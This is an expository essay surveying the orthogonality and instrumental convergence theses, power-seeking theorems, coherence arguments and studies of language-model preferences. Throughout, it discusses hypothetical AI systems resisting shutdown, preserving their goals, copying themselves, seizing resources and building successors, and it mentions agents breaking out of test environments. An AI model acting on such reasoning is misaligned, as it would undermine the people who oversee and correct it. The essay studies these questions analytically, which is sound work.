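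The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more modest claim, that learning to notice what matters morally may be linked to learning to notice what matters for knowledge. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, developers might find it hard to remove moral sensitivity from a system without damaging its general intelligence. Dung replies that noticing what is right still differs from wanting to do it. This is true but doesn't refute Railton's claim, which is about what usually happens as minds develop. Experiments on how AI systems learn could provide more evidence.

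### Müller and Cannon's charge

The best-known argument that intelligence includes reflection on goals doesn't try to prove that every superintelligence would be good. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue instead that the usual case for danger changes the meaning of a word halfway through. They set it out like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
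2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but that each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. In the premise about control, it means more of the general intelligence that humans have, which lets them think about their goals and change them. In the premise about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a goal that someone else has set. If the word has two meanings, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

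Müller and Cannon then try using instrumental intelligence throughout the argument. A chess program has plenty of it but is no threat, because it considers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and think about its electricity supply, its opponent's psychology and the chance that someone will switch it off. People step outside the game all the time. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

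Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary superintelligent Go program. In the standard story, the program can work out that it cannot win if it is turned off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it supposedly never concludes that promises are worth keeping or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why its reasoning should stop at that point. If it stops earlier, the program isn't dangerous, and if it continues, the program may give up its goal.

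### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, answers in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but thinks it would rarely change that goal as a result.

His reason is that an agent needs some standard for judging its goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It still has its old goal, so it judges the change by which option leads to more paperclips. Keeping the old goal almost always does. An exception would be if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy its paperclips unless it switched, and offered to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ of them if it did. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead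 to more paperclips.

Häggström also thinks that the example of the Go program uses "accessible" in two senses. The program can consider the idea that promises are worth keeping, just as it can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but it may reject both. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", keeping a promise is no better than breaking one when the number of wins is the same. The program would be right to reject the claim that keeping the promise is better, and higher intelligence would make it less likely to accept that claim.

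I think this reply defeats the charge that the argument depends on two meanings of intelligence. A system can be better than any human at every intellectual task, including moral philosophy, and still use all of that ability to make paperclips. Müller and Cannon would need to show that reflection supplies a new standard for judging goals, and the ability to reflect doesn't do that by itself.

The assumption that the system has a fixed final goal is easier to challenge. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never been its final goal. He later admitted that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. AIXI has a stable goal by definition, but a system that acquires its aims through training may have a muddle of aims and use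 some to criticise others.

Humans have mixed motives, so the fact that they revise their goals supports Müller and Cannon less than they suppose. A man who gives up making money to care for his father probably loved his father all along, so he changed his plans because of something he already cared about. Dung adds that nobody revises the drive to breathe or eat, so people's most basic goals may be as fixed as a paperclip maximiser's. People with different mixtures of motives also often revise their goals in different directions.

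### Do shared beliefs lead to shared goals?

A newer argument for convergence starts from evidence about how AI models represent the world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, their internal representations become more alike because they are all learning about the same reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

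Huh and colleagues compared models trained on images with models trained on text, using pictures and their captions. A model represents each item as a point in a space with many dimensions, where similar items tend to be close together. If an image model places photographs of a heron and an egret close together, and a language model does the same with their captions, the two models' representations match for that pair. More capable language models matched image models more closely. But the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether this showed a strong match obscured by noise or a weak match.

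Later tests gave mixed results. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated the internal codes of one text model into those of another without any matching examples, which would be very difficult if the two had little structure in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even when the similarity is due to chance. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though different models still tended to place the same items close together.

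Future models could agree completely about the facts and still have opposite goals. A doctor and a poisoner may agree on precisely what dose of a drug is lethal, but the doctor uses this knowledge to stay below that dose and the poisoner uses it to exceed it.

The formula for expected value makes the same point, with P for probability and U for utility:

expected value of action a = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

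Two agents who agree completely about the facts have the same probabilities, P, but can still have different utilities, U. If one agent's utilities are the negatives of the other's, they rank all actions in opposite orders, so the best action for one is the worst for the other. Knowing what words such as "cruel" mean to people is also part of P, since it helps an agent predict what people will say and do. The agents' goals would come together only if some fact changed U, and Hume and Kant disagreed about whether any fact can do that.

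Models with similar representations may still have similar goals, because many developers train on much the same human writing and reward similar behaviour. But this similarity would come from the training, so a developer who wanted a model with different goals could train it differently.

### Curiosity, beauty and fairness

Some goals may be so useful that every intelligent agent would acquire them. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that curiosity is not one of them. An agent that never investigated anything would miss vital facts, but on the essay's account, curiosity is the human way of getting that job done, and a superintelligence could do it another way.

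An agent can decide what is worth finding out by calculating the value of information. Suppose a machine wants only to make titanium cubes and has time to open one mine. Mine A will yield enough metal for 50 cubes. Mine B is equally likely to yield enough for 120 or none, an average of 60, so without more information the machine opens B. If it surveyed B first, it could open B when there is metal and get 120 cubes, or open A when there isn't and get 50, for an average of 85. The survey is therefore worth up to 25 cubes. The machine will do the survey if it uses less than 25 cubes' worth of resources, even if it takes no pleasure in learning, and it will have no interest in surveys that can't affect its output.

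Some discoveries turn out to be valuable in ways nobody could have estimated in advance, and curiosity helps humans stumble on them. But a machine could notice that investigating oddities sometimes leads to such discoveries, and adopt a policy of doing so when it takes little effort.

The essay treats novelty in the same way. An agent that loves cheesecake might spend a million years using up a galaxy to try every plausible recipe, then eat the best one for the rest of time. It explores for as long as exploring helps and then stops, without getting bored. Telling such a machine that it would be happier with human feelings wouldn't persuade it to change. The machine that wants titanium cubes can correctly predict that, once changed, it would enjoy being happy and never want to go back. It would still refuse the change, because it can also predict that it would make fewer cubes.

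The essay mentions beauty and fairness as further hopes and says that the argument covers most of human psychology, but it doesn't work through either of them. Beauty fits fairly well. If a mathematician's sense of beauty is useful because elegant ideas often lead to discoveries, a machine could learn to predict which ideas will do so without enjoying them. Fairness depends on other agents. A trader who cheats loses customers, so dealing fairly is a good policy for many different goals, but only while cheating has a cost. (Such shared means are a separate matter from shared final goals.)

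All of this shows that an agent doesn't need to value curiosity for its own sake, but it is weaker evidence about what AI systems will be like. Evolution gave humans curiosity because it was useful, and we came to value it for itself. According to the essay, training might do something similar to language models, but any such drives would probably differ from ours, and an AI might replace them with something more efficient. But an AI that valued curiosity for its own sake would have a reason to keep it, just as the cube-maker has a reason to keep its cubes.

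### Constraints without a single destination

Many positions lie between the two theses. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, imagines a superintelligence's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the system reflects on it and revises it. A convergence point is a goal at which this movement can end. If the orthogonality thesis is right, nearly every goal is a convergence point, while full moral convergence would leave only one. There could also be a hundred, or none, in which case the goal would keep changing forever.

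If there were a hundred convergence points, a superintelligence's starting goal would affect which one it reached, just as the starting square affects which of two peaks the walker reaches. Developers couldn't give it any goal they liked, since many goals would change into something else, but they could try to start it close to a good convergence point. Häggström notes that even a single true morality might leave several convergence points if it let agents break ties as they pleased.

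Several writers argue for constraints of this kind. Lincoln Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, thinks that at least two of the three exceptions Bostrom calls weak are strong. (He is not the Cannon who wrote with Müller.) *Orthogonality is expensive*, another forum post, argues that complete generality is too inefficient to be the normal case. A planner that works equally well for every goal can't use many of the shortcuts available to one built for a particular kind of task. Real systems may therefore have skills and goals that are hard to separate, and some combinations may be impractical to build.

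*Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, a preprint, goes further and claims to refute the thesis. It argues that intelligence depends on embodiment, citing the fact that AIXI can perform arbitrarily well or badly depending on the reference machine that interprets it. This suggests that a given body may suit some goals better than others. But different bodies would then suit different goals, which is a reason to expect intelligent agents' goals to vary.

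## Would different goals still lead to the same behaviour?

Agents with different final goals may still want many of the same things along the way, as two drivers with different destinations both want a full tank. Instrumental convergence is the claim that this is true of most final goals. If it is correct, people could predict some of what a superintelligence would do without knowing its final goal.

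In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom, who named the thesis, thinks the word "drive" wrongly suggests a felt urge, since most people have good reason to fill in a tax return without having a drive to do it.

### Four shared means

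Steve Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicts that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. Each prediction rests on a separate argument and has exceptions.

A chess-playing robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it a fear of death, because it can't play chess while it is off. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists. Bostrom adds that for software, it may not matter which copy survives, as long as something with the same goal does. The reasoning fails for an agent whose only goal is to end its own existence. A less contrived exception is an agent whose replacement would achieve its goal better. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* assumes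 that an advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its own goals, but if a newer robot would play more and better chess, the old one's goal would favour letting itself be replaced.

An agent also has a reason to keep its goals. Omohundro imagines an arsonist getting a book-loving agent to want to burn books, which would be a disaster by the agent's current standards. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives a case where this reasoning fails because the agent can't pursue its goal without giving it up. The agent wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing it changes the agent's only goal to pressing the right one, and pressing the right one changes it back.

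An agent might also change its goals for more ordinary reasons. Bostrom suggests that an agent nobody trusts might make keeping its promises a final goal and let others check that it has done so. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a harsher version, in which an agent comes to value revenge for its own sake so that its enemies believe its threats. Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals at all. Even if they are right, Häggström's paperclip maximiser would usually keep its goal.

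Better thinking is useful for many goals because its benefits last. A chess robot that finds a faster algorithm will play better in every later game. Bostrom points out that intelligence also has drawbacks, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence of its own. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

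Resources are useful for much the same reason. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that tries to get more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. Even a machine with a modest goal might keep acquiring resources. Bostrom's example is a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to keep checking the count, for as long as it had no better use for them. But if a system's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay it.

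### Useful things that nobody pursues

The philosopher Gallow objects that the usual argument moves too quickly from "this would be useful" to "the agent will pursue it". Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail.

Defenders of the thesis often reply that acquiring resources would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't know how large the downsides are without knowing the agent's goals. A machine that wants to spend every moment calculating digits of pi might not want to stop even briefly to acquire resources.

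This answer works for some goals but not for the ones that worry Bostrom most. He imagines a self-replicating space probe that could gather resources from much of the observable universe, with little effort needed beyond building and launching the first one. A machine built to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would lose a little calculating time by launching such a probe and gain a vast number of computers. Its goal has no upper limit and extends far into the future, so resources are much more valuable to it than to the system fetching milk.

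The argument also needs an account of what it means for something to "promote" a goal, as *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out. The paper considers the accounts philosophers have offered, including one based on probability, and argues that they don't support the dangerous conclusion.

### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replaced these examples with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. For example, suppose a robot faces two doors. The left door leads to room A, and the right door leads to a hall with doors to rooms B, C and D. The robot will stay forever in whichever of the four rooms it enters, and its only goal is the reward there.

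Suppose the four rewards are 9, 5, 2 and 1, which can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways. Room A has the 9 in six of these, and one of the rooms off the hall has it in the other 18, so the right door is best three times in four. The same is true if the four rewards are drawn independently from any single continuous distribution, since each room is then equally likely to have the highest.

The theorem doesn't depend on drawing rewards in this way. If a set of rewards makes room A the best, swapping the rewards of A and B makes room B the best. Every assignment that favours the left door can therefore be paired with one that favours the right door, so at most half of the assignments can favour the left door. Turner and colleagues extend this to other environments in which one set of lasting outcomes contains a copy of another, provided that neither set overlaps with the remaining outcomes.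 They prove that at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

An agent that is shut down cannot move on to any other outcome. If an agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, and could instead reach many other lasting outcomes, avoiding shutdown is best under most reward functions. With 999 other lasting outcomes and independent rewards, for example, shutdown would be best under only one reward function in a thousand. Turner and colleagues describe a position in the video game Pac-Man where going left means immediate death and the other directions lead to thousands of possible lasting outcomes. Most reward functions favour staying alive there, even though most are nothing like the game's real scoring system.

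Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a situation as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be the best one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a case in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, but the first is best only one time in three.

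A traveller choosing between three towns can face the same odds. The train goes to all three, while the bus goes to only two but gets there very slightly sooner. If the value of each town is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3, so the train gives the traveller more power. But the best town is on the bus route two times in three, and the traveller then takes the bus because it is faster.

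### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies only to optimal behaviour in a finite environment that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that most real tasks involve hidden information, though they expect their main conclusions to generalise. They also say nobody yet has a formal account of when an agent that seeks power will take it from others.

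The count also depends on how finely the reward function divides up outcomes. Suppose the robot's left door now leads to shutdown, and its reward function distinguishes between shutdown before the job, halfway through it and after it. If the robot can choose between these, each door leads to three possible outcomes, and with independent rewards each door is best half the time. Part of the result therefore comes from treating every kind of shutdown as a single outcome.

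The theorem also faces the familiar objection that developers don't choose goals at random. Bales and colleagues credit this point to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but counting reward functions can't show how hard it is for designers to find such a function.

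### How strong is the pull?

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that an agent called Sia has random goals. How much she likes each possible future is a random number, drawn independently of the others, with the same average for every future and an equal chance of falling above or below it. In any single choice between two acts, Sia is then just as likely to prefer either one, even if one act gains resources and the other gives them up.

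Gallow finds three biases when a decision has more options or more steps. One is that Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of an uncertain act is an average over good and bad futures, so it is rarely the best option, while an act with a certain outcome is more likely to be the best or the worst. In his example with three acts, Sia's probabilities of choosing each are 38, 33 and 29 per cent, so this bias is fairly small.

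Sia is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she can keep them and then choose prize a or prize b, or change them in a way that guarantees she will choose a. Keeping them allows two futures, while changing them allows one. If she is equally likely to prefer each of the three futures, she will keep her desires two times in three. This is the same reasoning as for the robot's doors, and it also implies that she is biased towards acts that leave her more choices later.

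Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking or resources. He uses a game of Russian roulette to show that the option leading to more choices can also be the more dangerous one. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round that has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Many possible plans begin with playing but only one begins with the safe option, so a randomly chosen Sia will probably play.

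He also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". If you ask someone to pick a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

Critics reply that resources are useful because they increase what an agent can do later, and that Gallow's simple decisions leave this out. Suppose Sia is equally likely to choose any of twelve plans, and ten of them begin by raising money. She will raise money first five times in six. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow said he was "not at all confident" about what random desires would lead to in a decision of this kind, but stood by his proof about individual plans.

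Critics also object to drawing the value of each future independently, because an agent that likes a future with a million paperclips will probably also like one with a million and one. Gallow answered that anyone who rejects his way of assigning probabilities should propose an alternative, which is a fair demand to make of both sides. Bales and colleagues point out that Gallow's negative results also assume random goals, so they are no better evidence about the goals of real systems than the theorem is.

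These arguments give little reason to expect nearly every agent to seek resources. They are much stronger for agents that want as much as possible of something physical over a very long time. Whether anyone will build such an agent matters more than what proportion of imaginable goals are of this kind.

### Would an AI want to build its successor?

Omohundro includes self-improvement among the basic drives and doubts that developers could prevent it. If they denied a system access to its own code, he expects it would look for a way around the restriction, perhaps by building other systems to do the work.

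But an improved system may have a different goal. Bales and colleagues summarise Peter Salib's argument that an AI unable to control the goals of its improved successor may see self-improvement as a risk to avoid. Omohundro also warned that a change which subtly altered a system's goals could make it behave very badly, by its present standards, throughout its future. He concluded that the system would study itself carefully before making changes, while Salib's argument suggests that it might not make them at all.

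Whether a machine should build a successor that might not keep its goal depends on what the goal is. Suppose a machine can make a million paperclips by itself, or build a successor that will make ten million if it keeps the goal and none if it doesn't. If the machine's goal is to maximise the expected number of paperclips, it should build the successor when the goal has more than a 10 per cent chance of surviving. If its goal is only to make at least a million, and it is 99 per cent sure of doing so itself, it should not build the successor even when the goal has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. With either goal, the machine has a stronger reason not to build the successor if one with a different goal would destroy paperclips.

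If each successor has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the goal, the goal has only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten generations. The machine that maximises expected output would still build successors, because each generation multiplies its expected output by nine. An agent that gave more weight to avoiding failure would stop much earlier.

Two of the shared means, protecting one's goals and improving one's abilities, can conflict. An agent with a strong reason to protect its goals has less reason to build a successor it can't control. It could still make improvements that don't change its goals, such as moving to faster hardware, or wait until it knew how to pass its goals on. Waiting would be riskier if a rival were about to build something more powerful.

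The successor problem therefore gives some agents a reason to delay or refuse, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. People currently decide when to build the next AI system. As long as they do, an AI can help build its successor because someone gave it the job, whether or not that serves its own goals.

### Means and habits in trained systems

Trained systems can acquire useful things without treating them as means to a goal. Bales and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Rohin Shah and others, who trained an AI system to collect virtual apples while avoiding attacks from monsters. The system learned to collect shields, which protected it. When the researchers moved it to an environment without monsters, it kept collecting shields, even though this wasted effort.

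In the original environment, the system seemed to behave as Omohundro would predict. The new environment showed that it was collecting shields out of a habit that training had rewarded, not because it had worked out that they would help. Behaviour learned this way could be easier to train away, but it could also persist when it served no goal.

The same comparison would help explain why a language model avoids being shut down. It might do so because shutdown would prevent it from finishing a task, because training rewarded it for getting past obstacles, because it was imitating stories about AI, or because its instructions were unclear. If finishing the task is the reason, the behaviour should disappear when shutdown no longer affects the task. If unclear instructions are the reason, it should disappear when the model is clearly told to allow shutdown. Incidents in which AI agents have broken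 out of their test environments are harder to interpret because they were not experiments designed to separate these explanations.

### The same means, different targets

Even if every superintelligence sought all four means, they would not all be aiming for the same outcome. Two machines that want the world's iron, one for paperclips and the other for bridges, have a reason to fight over it or trade. Their plans might look identical for years while they built mines and power stations, and differ only when they began to use the metal.

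"Self-preservation" also means something different for each agent, since each has a reason to preserve itself or other agents that share its goals. If agents with different goals all keep those goals, the goals will stay different. The most plausible of the shared means therefore counts against the idea that very intelligent agents will come to share one final goal.

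## Would a superintelligence be one agent with one goal?

The paperclip maximiser and the cube-making machine each have a single utility function because their inventors gave them one. Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, so a real superintelligence might have a jumble of aims, or none that lasts from one task to the next. One argument is that any very capable system will nevertheless come to behave as if it had a single consistent goal. A separate argument is that one system will end up in charge, whatever the others want.

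### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers an opera ticket to a cricket ticket, a cricket ticket to a circus ticket, and a circus ticket to an opera ticket. It starts with the opera ticket. A dealer offers it the circus ticket in exchange for the opera ticket and a dollar, and it accepts. It then pays a dollar to swap the circus ticket for the cricket ticket, and another to swap the cricket ticket for the opera ticket. After three trades it has the ticket it started with and three dollars less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

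Philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses such cases to argue that certain preferences are irrational, because an agent who has them would pay for something it could have kept for free, even if it knew in advance which choices it would face. Writers on AI use them to make a prediction. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, traces this use to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro and sets out the argument roughly like this:

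1. Unless an agent can be described as maximising expected utility, it is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another in some way it cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose such strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems can be described as maximising expected utility.

The description comes from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent's choices fit some utility function, in the expected-value sense, if and only if its preferences between gambles meet four conditions:

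- **completeness:** given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent
- **transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C
- **independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to one with the same chance of B, when the rest of the two gambles is identical
- **continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

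The ticket-holder breaks the theorem's transitivity condition. But the theorem includes nothing about dealers or losses, so it cannot by itself support the argument's first premise. Showing that breaking a condition leads to losses requires a money pump for that condition.

### An agent that cannot be pumped

Thornley mainly disputes completeness. Suppose an agent has to choose between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If it were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. But the two things are so different that a dollar might not change its preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg plus a dollar, but the egg plus a dollar must have a higher utility than the egg alone.

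This agent's preferences allow a losing series of trades but don't force it to accept them all. It could start with the egg and a dollar, swap them for the album because it has no preference against doing so, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. To avoid this, Thornley suggests a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, the agent would then keep the album. He shows that the agent can follow this rule without ever acting against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can plan ahead. No money pump for completeness can then exploit it. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions all assume completeness, so they don't apply to this agent either.

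In a comment on Thornley's essay, one reader calls completeness reasonable and asks for an example of a powerful, economically useful system that lacks it and doesn't seem very dumb. Humans may be one. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that incomplete preferences are everywhere in ordinary life. Someone who could never say whether they would rather have been a surgeon or a cellist can still be an excellent surgeon. This shows that incomplete preferences are compatible with great ability, but not that a machine under heavy competitive pressure would keep them.

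Other defenders reply that an agent with gaps in its preferences would make commitments that gradually filled them in. Thornley's rule is a sort of commitment, but a weak one, because it stops the agent from trading down after it has chosen the album but still lets it choose the egg when the same choice comes up next year.

Even circular preferences can survive competition. Suppose three directors must choose a city for a new office. Ann ranks them London, Paris, Rome; Ben ranks them Paris, Rome, London; and Cath ranks them Rome, London, Paris. Two of the three prefer London to Paris, two prefer Paris to Rome, and two prefer Rome to London. The board's preferences are therefore circular, like the ticket-holder's, although no director's are. Companies still take majority votes because rivals seldom get a chance to exploit this, and because voting has other advantages. Developers, or an AI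 system improving its successor, may likewise find better uses for their effort than removing every inconsistency.

The conclusion of the argument is also weaker than it sounds, because any behaviour maximises some utility function if we describe the outcomes finely enough. The ticket-holder may have wanted the opera ticket at noon, the circus ticket at one o'clock, the cricket ticket at two and the opera ticket again at three, and valued this sequence at more than three dollars, in which case it got what it wanted. We can use the argument to predict what a system will do only if we also know something about what the system cares about. The argument is a reason to expect advanced systems to lose the inconsistencies that others could profit from, but not a reason to expect them to have one simple aim.

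### Do language models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the preferences of 23 language models fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model many pairs of outcomes and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated each question with the options reversed, since models often favour an option because of its position.

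They then gave every outcome an average score, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the average scores are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better such scores predict answers that the researchers did not use to calculate them, the more coherent the preferences are.

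Larger models did better on nearly every test of coherence. The largest had circular preferences in less than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, compared with 25 per cent for someone answering by coin toss. They also tended to value a gamble at close to its expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time. Larger models also gave lower scores to futures in which someone had reversed the models' strongest preferences.

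The models' preferences became more coherent and more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from developers training the models on overlapping data. If so, it isn't evidence that intelligence leads to one set of values.

Critics mostly object to inferring a model's values from its answers. The study reports, for instance, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A critic who reran part of the study suspected that the models were choosing which news they would rather hear, not whom they would save. When he rewrote the questions to make clear that the people in the other option would die, GPT-4o and a smaller version of it showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. The study's first author replied that a model's values stay fairly stable under different wordings and during long coding tasks, but agreed that they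 change when the model adopts a different persona.

The point about personas bears more on unity than the dispute about wording does. A novelist can write a miser and a saint and give each consistent preferences. If a model's utility function depends on the character it is playing, the tests show that each character is coherent, but they don't show that the model has one goal of its own. A consistent ranking also doesn't have to guide what a model does. A model could produce one by predicting what a typical person would say, without trying to bring about any of the outcomes it ranks.

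### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the question from the opposite direction and studied how models fail. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal should make the same mistake repeatedly, while a muddled system should make a different one each time. They divided errors accordingly:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a system's average result is from the right one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. Suppose three systems each set a thermostat twice, and the right setting is 20 degrees.

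| System | Settings | Bias² | Variance | Random share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 23 and 23 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Erratic | 17 and 23 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Mixed | 20 and 26 | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |

The last column shows what Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence. To measure it, they adapted the formula to science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually taking at least 30 answers to each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

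Errors became more random the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. This was partly because harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were considerably more random.

Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less random on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the models larger reduced bias faster than variance, so they seemed to learn to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

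Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) objects that this conclusion relies on two different meanings of "incoherent", and that the experiments would not have justified such forecasts whatever their results. A chess player may blunder differently in every game she loses, which makes her errors almost entirely random and so "incoherent" in the technical sense, but she still has the same goal of winning in every game.

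The measure also gives random error (variance) as a share of total error, so it can rise while random error falls. If bias² falls from 60 to 2 and variance from 40 to 8, the share doubles from 40 to 80 per cent, although random error has fallen by four-fifths. The amount of error may matter more than the share to anyone who has to rely on the system.

Other critics question what the hot mess paper measures. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models tested. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but says the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. The hot mess paper also reuses a 2023 survey in which people judged the more intelligent animals, humans, organisations and AI models to be less coherent. As *Notes on the hot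 mess theory of AI misalignment* mentions, the researcher surveyed his friends, so the survey is weak evidence about anything except their impressions.

The most important limitation, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that they chose tasks with a clear right answer, where the training goal and the intended goal were much the same. If developers reward the wrong thing, both random error and failure to follow the training goal could shrink as models become more capable, leaving models that consistently pursue the wrong goal.

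Averaging can also reduce randomness. When Hägele and colleagues combined several answers from one model, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If the mixed thermostat system in the table averaged nine attempts, the random share of its error would fall from 50 to 10 per cent. An agent can't average actions it can't undo, such as sending an email or selling a company, but it could compare several plans before acting.

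### Why both studies can be right

The two studies seem to disagree about whether larger models are more coherent because they measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether one-letter answers to simple comparisons fit a single ranking, while Hägele and colleagues tested whether models fail in the same way each time on difficult tasks. A model could rank a thousand outcomes consistently and still bring about the one it ranks highest only some of the time, because it goes wrong at a different step on each attempt. One-letter answers also leave little room for long chains of reasoning, where errors became most random.

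An experiment could combine the two studies by first working out how a model ranks outcomes, then letting it act on long tasks many times and recording how often it steered towards the outcomes it ranked highest. If that figure rose clearly with model size, across different personas, it would be much better evidence for a single goal than either study provides. Both studies also used models that developers have since far surpassed, so they are more useful for learning how to measure coherence than for judging how coherent the newest systems are.

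### How one system might come to dominate

A world could end up with a single goal if one mind took control, even if most minds in it were muddled. Bostrom calls a world with one decision-maker a singleton, and that decision-maker could be a machine or a world government. According to an essay in the magazine *Palladium*, he coined the term in 2005 and said he believed that history leads to a singleton, though he left the question open.

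The usual route to a single dominant system is a lead that grows. Suppose two projects follow the same growth path, but one starts six months earlier. In the growth model with returns of 1.5 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, the first project's software is about 1.4 times as good as the second's when the second starts. Measured from the first project's start, the ratio rises to 2.4 after 40 months, 5 after 50 months and 24 after 55 months. With returns of 0.7, the ratio instead falls from about 1.5 to 1.2 over the same period. The same head start can therefore be decisive or trivial, depending on whether growth accelerates.

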